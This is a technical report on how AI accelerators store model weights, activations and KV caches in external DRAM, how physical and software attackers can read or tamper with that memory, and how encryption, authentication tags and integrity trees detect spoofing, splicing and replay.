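# Detecting tampering with model weights and activations in AI accelerator memory

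## What an AI chip keeps in external memory, and how it gets there

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units. A model's weights, the trained numbers that define it, rarely fit on the processor die, so the accelerator keeps them in separate dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, along with many of its intermediate results. In this report, external memory means all DRAM outside the processor die, including DRAM in the same package. Someone who can reach the memory cells or the wires connecting them to the processor may be able to copy a model, feed forged data to the processor or corrupt the stored data. Methods for detecting such tampering include cryptographic checks on stored data, error-correcting codes, checks on the weights themselves and sensors that detect a probe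 on the wires.

The chipmakers Cerebras and Groq tried to do without external memory by filling very large chips with SRAM, the fast but bulky memory on a processor's die. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add DRAM (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

### One step of inference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a trained model, called inference, has two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and each new token becomes the input to the next step. The chip's arithmetic speed often limits prefill, while its memory limits decode.

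A decode step begins by turning the latest token into a list of numbers, which then passes through the model's layers in order. For each layer, the processor requests the weights from the memory controller, a circuit normally on the processor die. The controller translates the address into a position in a particular DRAM chip and schedules the commands to fetch the data. The weights pass through on-chip caches to the arithmetic units, which multiply them with the incoming numbers to produce the layer's activations. A GPU does this work in a series of short programs called kernels. In NVIDIA's description of its Rubin GPU, one kernel writes activations to memory and the next reads them back. Small activations may stay in the on-chip cache.

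Each layer also has an attention stage, which relates the current token to all the earlier ones using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) explains that recomputing these at every step would be wasteful, so the accelerator stores them in the KV cache. At each step, it adds the new token's key and value to the cache and reads all the old ones. After the last layer, the accelerator outputs the next token and starts again from the first layer's weights.

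### How a DRAM chip reads and writes

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells form a grid of rows and columns called a bank, and a chip has many banks that can work in parallel. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the commands used to access a bank. The controller first sends an activate command with a row address, and the chip copies the entire row into a row buffer. A read command with a column address then puts the selected part of the row on the data wires. To write, the controller sends new data over the same wires into the row buffer and the row's cells. A precharge command closes the row so that the bank can open another.

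A row holds a kilobyte or more, but one access moves only 32 bytes in HBM4, the newest memory for accelerators, and 64 bytes in DDR5, the usual memory for servers. Reading a long run of data in order is efficient because the controller can make many accesses to one open row. Commands and addresses travel on separate wires from the data. In HBM4, according to Nam and colleagues, each 64-bit data channel has ten pins for row commands and eight for column commands.

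Capacitors leak, so the controller must also keep issuing refresh commands. For HBM2, Olgun and colleagues give an average of one command every 3.9 microseconds, which is enough to restore every cell within a set window, such as 32 milliseconds. For GDDR6, a memory for graphics cards, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same window and an interval of at most 1.9 microseconds between commands.

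In this basic exchange, the DRAM chip and the memory controller don't authenticate each other. The chip carries out any valid command that arrives with the right timing, and the controller reads whatever signals are on the data wires at the expected moment. Verifying that the data are genuine requires an additional mechanism.

### Where the memory sits

The packaging mostly determines how hard those wires are to reach. DDR memory comes on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard, and a technician can pull them out by hand. *Pudding* (2026), a paper on computing inside DRAM, describes how the chips on a module work in lockstep to fill a data bus that is typically 64 bits wide. LPDDR, a low-power type, is usually soldered to the board or inside the processor's package. One exception is NVIDIA's Vera server processor, which uses replaceable LPDDR modules, according to HotHardware's *Here's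 NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip*. GDDR chips are soldered around the GPU on a graphics card. Solder prevents a quick swap, but the wires still cross a circuit board.

Large accelerators typically use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack has several DRAM dies on a base die, connected vertically through the silicon. JEDEC, the body that standardises memory, specifies 2,048 data lines for an HBM4 stack, with a bandwidth of up to 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) and a capacity of up to 64 GB. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry so many fine wires, so manufacturers mount the stacks and the processor side by side on a shared layer, usually of silicon, inside one package.

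That layer is called an interposer, a word also used for an attack tool. A packaging interposer is a legitimate part that joins an accelerator to its HBM. A memory interposer is a device an attacker places between processor and memory, for instance between a DDR module and its slot, to watch or alter the signals. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) note in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks and defences, that someone who can probe the bus can monitor and modify the data, the addresses and the type of each request.

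The layout of HBM is also changing. JEDEC's new SPHBM4 standard puts the DRAM dies of HBM4 on a cheaper organic substrate with 512 data lines, each running four times as fast, and the wires to the processor may be longer. NVIDIA has announced a custom base die that moves the memory controller from the processor die into the HBM stack (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth*). Designers usually put memory checks in the controller, and a check that moves into the stack with it no longer covers the link between the stack and the processor.

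### Seventy gigabytes for every token

A dense model uses all its layers in full for every token. If it has 70 billion weights at one byte each, the weights take up 70 GB. When the model serves one user at a time (batch size one), each decode step reads nearly all of the 70 GB. The main exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers, because each step needs only one row of it.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the shortest possible time for a step as

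$$t_{\min} = \frac{W + K}{B}$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $K$ the size of the KV cache and $B$ the peak memory bandwidth. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of HBM4 at 19.2 TB/s for its current Rubin GPU. The weights alone then take 70 / 19,200 seconds, about 3.6 milliseconds, which caps the output at roughly 270 tokens per second. (Older descriptions of Rubin have 22 TB/s; NVIDIA lowered the figure in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.)

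The KV cache adds little at first. Its size is

$$K = 2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot d \cdot n \cdot b$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads per layer, $d$ numbers per head, $n$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number; the 2 stands for key and value. With 80 layers, 8 heads and 128 numbers per head, a plausible shape for a model of this size, one byte per number gives about 164 kilobytes per token. A text of 8,000 tokens needs 1.3 GB, less than 2% of the traffic. At 128,000 tokens it needs 21 GB, and the share is 23%. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts the weights at 90% to 99% of memory traffic in typical workloads with small to medium batches. Large batches change this, because one pass over the weights serves all the users in a batch while each user has a separate KV cache. A hundred users with 8,000 tokens each would need 131 GB of KV cache, nearly twice the size of the model.

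Real chips are slower than the formula predicts. When Chen ran models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs, the older H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth in the main test, partly because launching each kernel takes time. A 70-billion-weight model moves more data per launch, so it would probably come closer to the peak. Designers of a memory check still have to plan for peak bandwidth, because a check that cannot keep up with it becomes a bottleneck.

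At 32 bytes per access, 19.2 TB/s is 600 billion accesses per second. Rubin has eight HBM stacks with 32 channels each, so a circuit that checked every access on one channel would have to start more than two checks per nanosecond. Software on the host is far slower. *LÆGIS*, by Yang and Jog, reports a measured 1.3 GB per second for encryption by a GPU driver on the server's main processor, in code that does not run in parallel. At that speed, one pass over the 70 GB would take 54 seconds.

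### Three kinds of data, three patterns of access

Weights, activations and the KV cache share the same DRAM, but the accelerator writes and reads them very differently.

| | Weights | Activations | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | Once, when the model is loaded | Throughout every step | One entry per layer for each new token |
| Read | In full at every decode step, layer by layer | Soon after writing, usually by the next kernel | All earlier entries, at every later step |
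| Size in the example, one user | 70 GB | Kilobytes in decode, megabytes in prefill | 1.3 GB at 8,000 tokens |
| Contents of one address | Fixed until another model replaces this one | Replaced again and again | Fixed until the text ends and the space goes to another |

Weights are the simplest case. They are read-only during inference, and *ITME* (2026), a design for cheaper memory tiers, describes the accelerator as using them in a strict layer-by-layer sequence. A check value for each block can be computed before the model serves any users. An attacker who records a block of weights and replays it later also gains nothing, because the old copy is identical to the current one, at least until the operator loads a new model into the same addresses.

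The same trick is dangerous with activations because an address that held one layer's results a moment ago now holds another's, so an old copy is genuine data but wrong. The KV cache falls somewhere in between. *BitROM* (2025) points out that each step writes to it once, while the number of reads grows with the text. Generating 8,000 tokens from a very short prompt takes about 8,000 writes per layer and some 32 million reads of single entries. A corrupted entry therefore keeps affecting the computation for as long as the text continues.

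Much of this traffic is predictable. Lee and colleagues observe that neural-network accelerators move data in regular patterns fixed in advance, so the chip can often work out how many times it has written a block without storing a count for each one. Access is less regular in mixture-of-experts models, which divide parts of each layer into "experts" (256 in DeepSeek-V3) and use only a few per token, so which weights the chip reads depends on the input. The weights still don't change during inference, but training updates them, so the first column of the table doesn't apply to training.

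### Encryption, tags and the trust boundary

Encryption turns data into ciphertext that is unreadable without a secret key. On servers with encrypted memory, a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it after reading it back. This hides the data but does not show that it is genuine. Altered ciphertext still decrypts, usually to noise, and the processor computes with the result.

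A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag, computed from the data and a secret key, used to detect changes to the data. The controller stores a tag with each block it writes, recomputes the tag when it reads the block, and raises an alarm if the two differ. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag, and each guess at a 64-bit tag has a one in $2^{64}$ chance of being right. An old block returned with its old tag still passes, so some designs add version numbers. Tags also use bandwidth. In the example, eight bytes of tag for every 64 bytes of data would add 8.75 GB of memory traffic per token, which would take nearly half a millisecond.

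Whether a designer accepts that overhead depends on the trust boundary, which encloses the components assumed to be beyond the attacker's reach. Only data that cross the boundary need protection from the attacker. Lee and colleagues report that some security models for GPUs place HBM inside it, since an attacker cannot easily tap a bus within the package. Yang and Jog make the same assumption, with data encrypted between processor and GPU but stored in HBM as plaintext.

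Confidential computing uses hardware isolation meant to protect a workload from the operator of the machine it runs on. A cloud customer might use it to run a secret model on rented GPUs without trusting the cloud company's administrators. Before sending the weights, the customer asks for attestation, which is signed evidence from the chip about its identity, its configuration and the code it has loaded. That evidence covers what the chip can measure about itself, which normally doesn't include a device clipped onto the memory bus.

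## Readout, injection and overwriting: what each leaves behind

An attacker can do three things to external memory. Readout copies data, addresses or timing and changes nothing. Injection puts the attacker's own data or commands on the bus. Overwriting changes what the cells hold, by any route, including software on the same machine. These definitions describe what the attacker does, but the processor has access only to the results of its own reads, so a definition useful to a defender has to start from those results.

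### The rule every read must satisfy

Think of memory as a store with numbered addresses. It works correctly if every read returns the last value the processor wrote to that address. Let $L(a,t)$ be the value most recently written to address $a$ before time $t$, and $R(a,t)$ the value that a read of $a$ at time $t$ returns. The rule is

$$R(a,t) = L(a,t) \quad \text{for every read,}$$

and memory tampering is any act that breaks it. Elbaz, Champagne and colleagues (2009), in *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Authentication*, use the term memory authentication for the ability to verify that the rule holds.

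A read may also fail with an error. In a white paper on SEV-SNP, which isolates virtual machines from the software that runs them, AMD (2020) requires that a virtual machine that wrote A to a location either read A there later or receive an exception. Theorists have studied the same requirement since 1991 as memory checking. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, describe a user who keeps a large memory on an unreliable server and a little trusted storage locally. With high probability, the user gets either the correct value or a failure after each request. An attacker can therefore still halt the machine without violating the requirement, and no memory check can prevent this, because anyone who can reach the wires can cut them.

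When a read returns a wrong block, the block has one of three origins. In spoofing, it is a forgery that the processor never wrote. In splicing, the processor wrote it to a different address. In replay, the processor wrote it to the same address but has since replaced it. These cover every wrong block that a single read can return, because a block the processor wrote can be wrong only if it belongs to another address, is out of date, or both.

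Elbaz and colleagues illustrate all three with an attacker who connects a second memory to the bus through a switch. When the processor requests address 5, the attacker flips the switch and the second memory returns a copy of the data at address 1. In a language model, such a splice could replace one layer's weights with another's.

Replay is the hardest to catch because the restored block is genuine but out of date. *SecDDR* (2022) formally defines it as replacing the data and tag at address $a$, $(c,m)^a_{t_1}$, with the pair stored there at an earlier time, $(c,m)^a_{t_0}$. Any other change to the data or the tag fails the tag check with high probability. *MGX* (2020), a design for protecting accelerator memory, uses the term "freshness" for the missing guarantee that a value is the most recent one written to its address.

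### Why no data check can detect passive readout

Passive readout fully satisfies the rule. In *SecBus*, a scheme for protecting a memory bus, Su, Courcambeck and colleagues also distinguish passive probing, which violates confidentiality, from active probing, which threatens integrity and which they divide into spoofing, splicing and replay.

It follows that no check on the data can detect a passive probe. Such a check, however elaborate, is a calculation on the values the processor has written and read. Those values are the same whether or not someone is listening, so the chance of an alarm is the same too. A check that went off during readout would go off just as often on a clean machine. Longer tags don't help, and neither does checking more often. (A clumsy probe may disturb the signal enough to cause bit errors, but then it is no longer passive.)

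Some forms of readout require interfering with the machine. Lee and colleagues describe a cold-boot attack, in which the attacker forces an abnormal restart or moves the DRAM to another machine. This works because the memory cells hold their charge for a while without power, and cooling them gives the attacker more time. The attack leaves no trace in the data, but the owner may well notice that the server went down.

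Encryption makes copied data hard to use, but it doesn't always stop an attacker from reading it. Intel (2025) acknowledges that researchers with a passive memory interposer built a dictionary mapping ciphertext to plaintext for data with few possible values. This worked because current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time, a weakness that *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies as a root cause of several recent attacks. Encrypting the data also leaves the addresses and timing of requests visible.

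A probe can therefore be noticed only at the wires. An added device may change their electrical properties, which a sensor can measure. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that earlier interposers for DDR5 had to slow the memory bus, which made them easier to notice. Their own interposer runs at full speed, so a normal bus speed doesn't prove that the bus has no interposer.

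### How long the evidence lasts

Injection and overwriting can produce the same wrong read but leave very different evidence. In injection, a device answers a read in place of the memory, so the cells still hold the genuine data. Once the device stops responding, a second read returns the right value, and an investigator who copied the whole memory afterwards would find nothing wrong. Overwriting uses a false write command, which changes the cells. The memory module receives a command that the controller never sent, so comparing records of what the controller sent and what the module received would reveal the tampering.

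Overwritten data stay wrong until the next legitimate write. Activations are soon replaced, so the evidence is usually lost unless a check catches the error when the data are read. Weights are not rewritten during inference, and Lee and colleagues warn that corrupted weights can affect every later request. They add that training can often recover from the same damage because it keeps updating the weights.

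A check made at each read also can't detect an altered block until the processor reads it. This hardly matters for a dense model serving one user, since each decode step reads nearly all the weights and the check would find an altered block within about one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, an altered expert that few inputs use could go undetected for much longer.

### Detecting, preventing and recovering

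Detection produces an alarm, prevention makes an attack impossible or pointless, and recovery restores the right values. Vendors often call all three "protection", but a mechanism that does one may do nothing for the others.

SEV-SNP mainly prevents tampering. The processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and refuses writes from anyone else, so a malicious hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can't write to a customer's pages. The table doesn't stop a device that writes to the DRAM over the bus, and AMD puts attacks on the bus of a running machine out of scope. Encryption prevents an attacker from reading the data. An error-correcting code detects and repairs only a limited number of bit errors.

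An inference server should be able to recover fairly easily. It can reload the weights from a verified copy, rebuild the KV cache by rerunning prefill on the text, and repeat the step whose activations were corrupted. But it has to detect the tampering early, because it cannot take back output it has already sent to a user.

### Hard cases

An attacker can make memory return old data without recording or forging anything, by stopping a write from reaching the cells. De Meulemeester and colleagues' interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module discards it, then suppresses the module's error alert. The next read returns an outdated value that still decrypts properly. By the rule this is replay, although the attacker does not record a block and insert it later, as Elbaz and colleagues describe. A freshness check would catch it. The suppressed alert is also evidence if the module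 or another circuit keeps a record of it.

Memory writes can be lost without any device attached to the memory bus. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a 2026 attack in which malicious firmware misconfigured the circuits that route memory traffic inside AMD's server processors. The processor then discarded the writes that should have set up SEV-SNP's table of page owners, but reported that the setup had succeeded. A sensor on the memory bus would not have detected the attack. On an accelerator, a write lost while a model is loading could leave part of the previous model in place.

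Two addresses can refer to the same memory cell. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, call this aliasing and note that operating systems use it legitimately when they map memory into programs. Aliasing is dangerous when the processor treats the two physical addresses as separate. An attacker who only reads through the second address is performing readout. Tampering begins when the attacker writes through the second address. A read of the first address then returns either a block that belongs elsewhere, which is splicing, or an older block that the attacker saved from the first address, which is replay.

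The evidence an alias leaves depends on how it was created. The 2025 Battering RAM attack used a memory interposer, so there was a device to find. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes Download More RAM, an attack in which software with privileged access rewrites a small configuration chip on the memory module. The computer then registers more memory than it has, and some of the extra addresses lead to cells already in use. This attack leaves the wiring untouched, but the stated capacity doesn't match that of the memory chips.

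Intel added a check to SGX, its technology for isolating parts of a program, to detect some aliases. According to Johnson and colleagues, the processor uses one of the spare bits meant for error correction to mark each block it writes through the protected path. If a protected read finds a block without the mark, the processor returns a fixed value and disables SGX. The mark cannot reveal an alias between two protected addresses, because blocks written through either address carry it. Trusted firmware checks for those aliases when the machine starts, so it does not detect any that appear later.

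Rowhammer flips bits in one DRAM row by activating neighbouring rows very frequently. Every command on the bus is valid, and none has to address the damaged row. The processor never wrote the altered block, so this is spoofing, even if the attacker has little control over the forged value. Lee and colleagues mention that electromagnetic pulses and lasers can also flip bits, which requires physical access but no commands. Bits also flip by accident, and the rule does not distinguish these flips from deliberate ones. An alarm shows that the data are wrong, but determining whether someone is to blame requires other evidence, such as a burst of activations next to the damaged row.

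The model's output doesn't reliably reveal tampering in such cases. Lee and colleagues review attacks in which 10 to 20 well-chosen bit flips reduced a network to random guessing, which any test would show. In other attacks, the network misclassified only certain inputs, and a general accuracy test could easily miss those errors.

Authorised but malicious software can edit the weights through normal writes. Every later read then returns the last value written, and the controller has computed valid tags for the new weights. The memory has worked correctly, so this is not memory tampering if the rule covers the processor as a whole. Su and colleagues say that their bus protection does not cover software exploits. Elbaz and colleagues also allow for a narrower rule that covers a single application, and AMD's covers a virtual machine. Under these narrower rules, a write from outside by a malicious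 operating system or hypervisor is a violation, but a write by malicious code inside the inference program is not.

Such an edit leaves two kinds of evidence. The cryptographic hash of the edited weights, a short fingerprint of the data, no longer matches the hash taken from the original model. The write commands are also suspicious, because nothing should write to the weights' addresses during inference. The presence of write commands would not help detect tampering with activations, because inference normally writes those to memory.

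Altering a model file before it is loaded isn't memory tampering under any version of the rule, because the processor reads back the same altered weights it wrote to memory. AMD leaves the virtual machine's owner responsible for protecting data read from disk, and recommends encrypting the disk. But encryption mainly hides the file. To detect a change, the owner has to compare the file's hash with a trusted one from the developer. The hash has to be computed on the copy that goes into memory, or an attacker could switch files after the check.

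The table lists where evidence of each act could appear, whether or not a given machine collects it. The data column includes tags and reference hashes, and the command column includes addresses, error alerts and the memory configuration.

| Act | Data | Command signals | Wire properties | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive readout | None | None | Possible change from the added device | None |
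| Spoofing by a device on the bus | Tag does not match | A write the controller never sent, if the device changes the cells | Possible change from the added device | Anything from no effect to nonsense |
| Splicing by a device on the bus | Mismatch, if the tag covers the address | An altered address, if the device redirects the request | Possible change from the added device | Often severe if layers are mixed up |
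| Replay by a device on the bus | Only a freshness check fails | A write the controller never sent, if the device changes the cells | Possible change from the added device | None for unchanged weights; varies for activations and KV cache |
| Dropped write | Only a freshness check fails | An error alert, unless the attacker suppresses it | Possible change from a device; none if the processor drops the write | Depends on what was lost |
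| Alias between two addresses | None until a write; then as for splicing or replay | Wrong capacity or address mapping | Possible change from a device; none if software made the alias | None until a write |
| Bit flips by disturbance | Error-correcting code for a few flips; tag for any number | Very frequent activation of nearby rows | None | From no effect to collapse, or errors on chosen inputs only |
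| Weights edited by authorised software | Tags valid; reference hash does not match | Writes to addresses that should be read-only | None | Whatever the editor intended, perhaps on chosen inputs only |
| Model file altered before loading | Tags valid; developer's hash does not match | None; loading looks normal | None | Whatever the editor intended, perhaps on chosen inputs only |

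## Proving that data are genuine, in the right place and current

A processor can detect spoofing, splicing and replay by storing a tag alongside each block, if the tag covers enough information. Most servers already encrypt their memory, but encryption alone detects none of these attacks.

### Why encryption doesn't reveal changes

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that turns 16 bytes of plaintext into 16 bytes of ciphertext under a secret key. A mode of operation specifies how to apply it to longer data. Servers mostly use the mode AES-XTS, which came from disk encryption. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, define it as

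$$T = \alpha^{j}\cdot E_{K_T}(N), \qquad C = T \oplus E_K(P \oplus T)$$

Here $P$ is the $j$-th 16-byte piece of plaintext in disk sector $N$, $C$ is its ciphertext, $E_K$ is AES with key $K$, and $\oplus$ is bitwise exclusive or. The tweak $T$ depends on the location and on a second key, $K_T$. Multiplying by $\alpha$, a fixed element of a finite field, gives each piece its own tweak. Memory encryption uses a physical address instead of the sector number.

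The formula has no input that changes with time, so if the processor writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the ciphertexts are identical. Equal plaintexts at different addresses produce different ciphertexts. Intel (2026) calls such a scheme a codebook and notes that each 64-byte block has four, one for every 16 bytes. Software can make the codebook less useful to an attacker by adding random bytes to sensitive values at each write, but this takes up space. Someone watching a memory bus gets a new snapshot of the ciphertext with every write, whereas Brož and Sedláček explain that the simplest threat model for disk encryption is a stolen device, where the thief sees only one.

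XTS also decrypts any ciphertext without an error, because AES maps 16-byte strings one-to-one onto 16-byte strings. If an attacker flips one bit, the 16 bytes containing it decrypt to noise and the rest of the block is unaffected. If the attacker puts back an old ciphertext from the same address, it decrypts to the old data. The US standards institute NIST approved XTS for storage devices. Dworkin (2010), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, explains that its designers wanted the ciphertext to be no longer than the plaintext, which left no room for a tag, and that they didn't design it for data in transit. A draft revision clarifies the scope of use and the limits on data per key, according to NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026).

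Counter mode solves the problem of repeated ciphertexts. The controller encrypts the address $a$, the piece number $j$ and a version number $v$ to make a pad, then combines the pad with the data:

$$C_j = P_j \oplus E_K(a, j, v)$$

The ciphertext changes with every write because $v$ does. The controller can also compute the pad while it waits for the data, if it already has the version number. But tampering becomes easier, because flipping a ciphertext bit flips only the corresponding plaintext bit. An attacker who knows the layout of a block could reverse the sign of one weight without knowing its value.

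Counter mode also fails badly if a version number repeats. Yang and Jog note that if two plaintexts $m_1$ and $m_2$ are encrypted with the same pad, their ciphertexts satisfy $c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$, so anyone who has both ciphertexts learns how the plaintexts differ. An attacker who can roll back a stored version number therefore threatens secrecy as well as integrity.

### What the tag has to cover

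Suppose the controller stores a tag $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c)$ with each block of ciphertext $c$. Spoofing now fails, since the attacker doesn't have the key $k$, but splicing still works because the attacker can copy the ciphertext and tag from address 1 to address 5, where they still match.

Adding the address to the tag's input, $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(a, c)$, stops this, because the controller recomputes the tag with address 5 and gets a different result. Intel's current server processors offer a tag of this kind in an optional mode called cryptographic integrity. According to Intel, the tag is 28 or 29 bits long and covers the ciphertext, the encrypted address and a few bits that record who owns the block. The processor keeps the tag in the memory's spare error-correction bits, which avoids using extra bandwidth but leaves fewer bits for correcting errors.

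Replay still works, because an old ciphertext and its old tag match at the address they came from. The tag therefore has to cover the version number too:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(a, v, c)$$

To check this tag, the controller needs the block's current version number $v$. If $v$ is stored in external memory beside the block, the attacker can restore the old ciphertext, tag and version number together, and the check will pass. Keeping $v$ on the chip prevents this, but 80 GB of memory has 1.25 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so at eight bytes each the version numbers would fill 10 GB of on-chip storage.

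The MAC itself has to be fast. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes one that Intel built into its processors. It treats a 64-byte block as eight words $X_0,\dots,X_7$, multiplies each by a secret word $k_j$, adds the products and masks the sum:

$$t = \Big[\sum_{j=0}^{7} X_j \cdot k_j\Big]_{56} \oplus \big[E_{K'}(a, v)\big]_{56}$$

The arithmetic is in a finite field, and $[\,\cdot\,]_{56}$ keeps 56 bits. The sum alone would be insecure, because an attacker who knew enough blocks and their sums could solve for the secret words. The mask hides the sum, and each pair of address and version number has its own mask. Computing the tag takes one AES operation and ten multiplications, two of them to reduce the result to field size.

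### A tree with its root on the chip

The version numbers also need protection from replay, but they take up less space than the data. The controller groups eight version numbers into a 64-byte block and gives the block its own tag and counter. It then groups eight of those counters into another block, which also gets a tag and a counter. This repeats, with each level an eighth the size of the one below, until the remaining counters fit on the processor die. That top level is the root of the integrity tree, the only part that must be out of the attacker's reach.

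Consider a small tree. A data block $D$ has version number $v$, stored with seven others in a block $V$. The tag of $V$ depends on a counter $u$, stored with seven others in a block $U$. The tag of $U$ depends on a root counter $r$ on the chip. To read $D$, the controller does the following:

1. It fetches $D$, $V$, $U$ and their tags from external memory.
2. It recomputes the tag of $U$ using $r$. If the tags match, the counter $u$ is genuine and current.
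3. It recomputes the tag of $V$ using $u$. If they match, so is the version number $v$.
4. It recomputes the tag of $D$ using its address and $v$. If they match, it passes the decrypted data to the processor.

The controller can compute the tags in any order, or all at once, as long as it holds back $D$ until every comparison has succeeded. If an attacker restores $D$, $V$, $U$ and all their tags to an earlier state, the old values are consistent with each other, but $r$ has advanced since then, so the old tag of $U$ no longer matches.

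To write a new value to $D$, the controller first verifies the old one exactly as above. It then advances $v$, $u$ and $r$, encrypts the new data and recomputes all three tags. Verifying data that are about to be replaced looks like a waste of time, but $V$ also contains the version numbers of seven neighbours. Without this check, an attacker could roll back a neighbour's version number just before the write. The controller would then compute a valid tag over the altered $V$, and the neighbour's old data would pass from then on. (The very first write has no old value to verify, so Gueron's design reserves a special counter value for blocks that the processor has never written.)

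### What a tree costs for 80 GB

For 80 GB in 64-byte blocks, eight-byte tags take 10 GB. Version numbers of eight bytes take another 10 GB, the counters above them 1.25 GB, and so on:

$$10\,\text{GB} \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \cdots\right) = 10\,\text{GB} \times \tfrac{8}{7} \approx 11.4\,\text{GB}$$

The total is 21.4 GB, more than a quarter of the size of the data. This excludes the tags on the counter blocks, which fit inside those blocks if the counters are slightly shorter than eight bytes. The tree needs eleven levels, because ten can cover only $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, of the 1.25 billion data blocks. If only the top block is on the chip and the controller caches nothing, reading one data block also requires fetching ten counter blocks and a block of tags, so twelve blocks cross the bus instead of one.

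Language models rarely come close to this worst case. A dense model reads its weights in order, and one block of version numbers serves eight consecutive data blocks, so with even a small cache the controller fetches each tag and counter only about once per pass. At the 19.2 TB/s of a Rubin GPU, one pass over 80 GB takes 4.2 milliseconds without checks, 5.3 with a tree and a cache, and 50 with a tree but no cache. Weights that don't change during inference need no version numbers, and some accelerator designs derive the version numbers of other data from the network's fixed schedule. A tree slows programs most when they access scattered memory addresses.

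Designers can make the tree flatter by using shorter counters, so that more fit in a block. *SecDDR*, the paper that supplied the formal definition of replay, simulates trees of three widths on a four-core server processor with 16 GB of memory, but the storage and level counts below are for 80 GB.

| Counters per 64-byte block | Storage for counters | Levels | Average slowdown in the simulation |
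|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.4 GB | 11 | 39% (with a tree of hashes over the tags) |
| 64 | 1.27 GB | 6 | 16% |
| 128 | 0.63 GB | 5 | 14% |

The slowdown is relative to a system that encrypts and tags its memory but doesn't detect replay. Short counters run out quickly, and the controller must then re-encrypt a whole group of blocks. *SecDDR* assumes that this never happens, so real trees with 64 or 128 counters per block would be somewhat slower. The workloads were general computing benchmarks, including graph algorithms with very scattered memory accesses. A dense language model would probably slow down less.

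Tags and counters add 22% to storage in the baseline design of *Reducing the Overhead of Authenticated Memory Encryption Using Delta Encoding* (Yitbarek and Austin, 2018). The paper reduces this overhead by putting the tags in the error-correction bits and encoding the counters in a sixth of the space.

### Intel's first engine and its successor

Intel's SGX originally had a complete integrity tree. Gueron describes the circuit, the Memory Encryption Engine, which worked alongside the memory controller and protected 128 MB of memory by default. Programs could use 96 MB of this, and most of the rest held tags, version numbers and counters. The tree's root, stored on the die, took up only 4 KB. Counters and tags were each 56 bits long, so eight counters and a tag fit in one 64-byte block with one byte left over.

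When the engine's cache held none of the blocks needed for a read, the engine fetched six: the data, their tag, the version number and three levels of counters. The cache held only verified values, so the engine could stop climbing the tree at the first one it found there. If the version number was in the cache, the engine fetched only the data and the tag. Gueron measured a Go-playing program on ten inputs and found slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, averaging 5.5%. The program fit entirely inside the protected region, so the measurement doesn't include the time larger programs would have spent swapping data in and out.

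Cloud customers wanted to run whole applications inside SGX, and Johnson and colleagues describe the two ways Intel could have enlarged the protected memory region. Adding on-chip storage for the integrity tree's root extends coverage only in proportion to the storage added. Adding a level to the tree multiplies coverage by eight, but each uncached access then needs one more block. They concluded that fetching the tree used too much bandwidth, and Intel switched its multi-processor servers to AES-XTS without a tree. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for replay protection on servers, reports that the older engine was hard to scale beyond 256 MB. An Intel support note gives 512 GB per processor for the first generation after the switch, about 2,000 times as much.

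In exchange, SGX lost its protection against altered and replayed data when the attacker has physical access. Intel still considers SGX protected against software attackers who try either, because access controls and checks for aliased addresses keep hostile software away from the protected memory. The tree had caught writes through an alias without a separate check. Cryptographic integrity, which Intel offers on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, restores some of the lost protection. In a 2026 technical paper, Intel says it helps against Rowhammer and rates its integrity protection against physical attacks as partial. The paper lists no replay protection against physical attacks, with or without cryptographic integrity. Researchers had already exploited this gap with a memory interposer in 2025.

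Intel did keep replay protection in one place, the link between two processors in the same server. Johnson and colleagues explain that this link combines replay protection with counter-mode encryption and tags. It doesn't need a tree because the processors at both ends can hold keys and keep count, while an ordinary DRAM chip can do neither.

### Giving the memory a key

If the processor and memory share a key, they can authenticate each transfer. Both keep a counter $n$ that advances with every transfer, and the sender attaches $\mathrm{MAC}_k(n, \text{data})$. If an attacker records a message and replays it later, it fails the check because the counter has changed. One counter covers the whole channel, so the overhead doesn't grow with the size of the memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing uses a similar method between the server's processor and the GPU. Yang and Jog explain that both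 sides derive the counter from the order of the transfers, which removes the need for a tree but makes it hard to encrypt data ahead of time.

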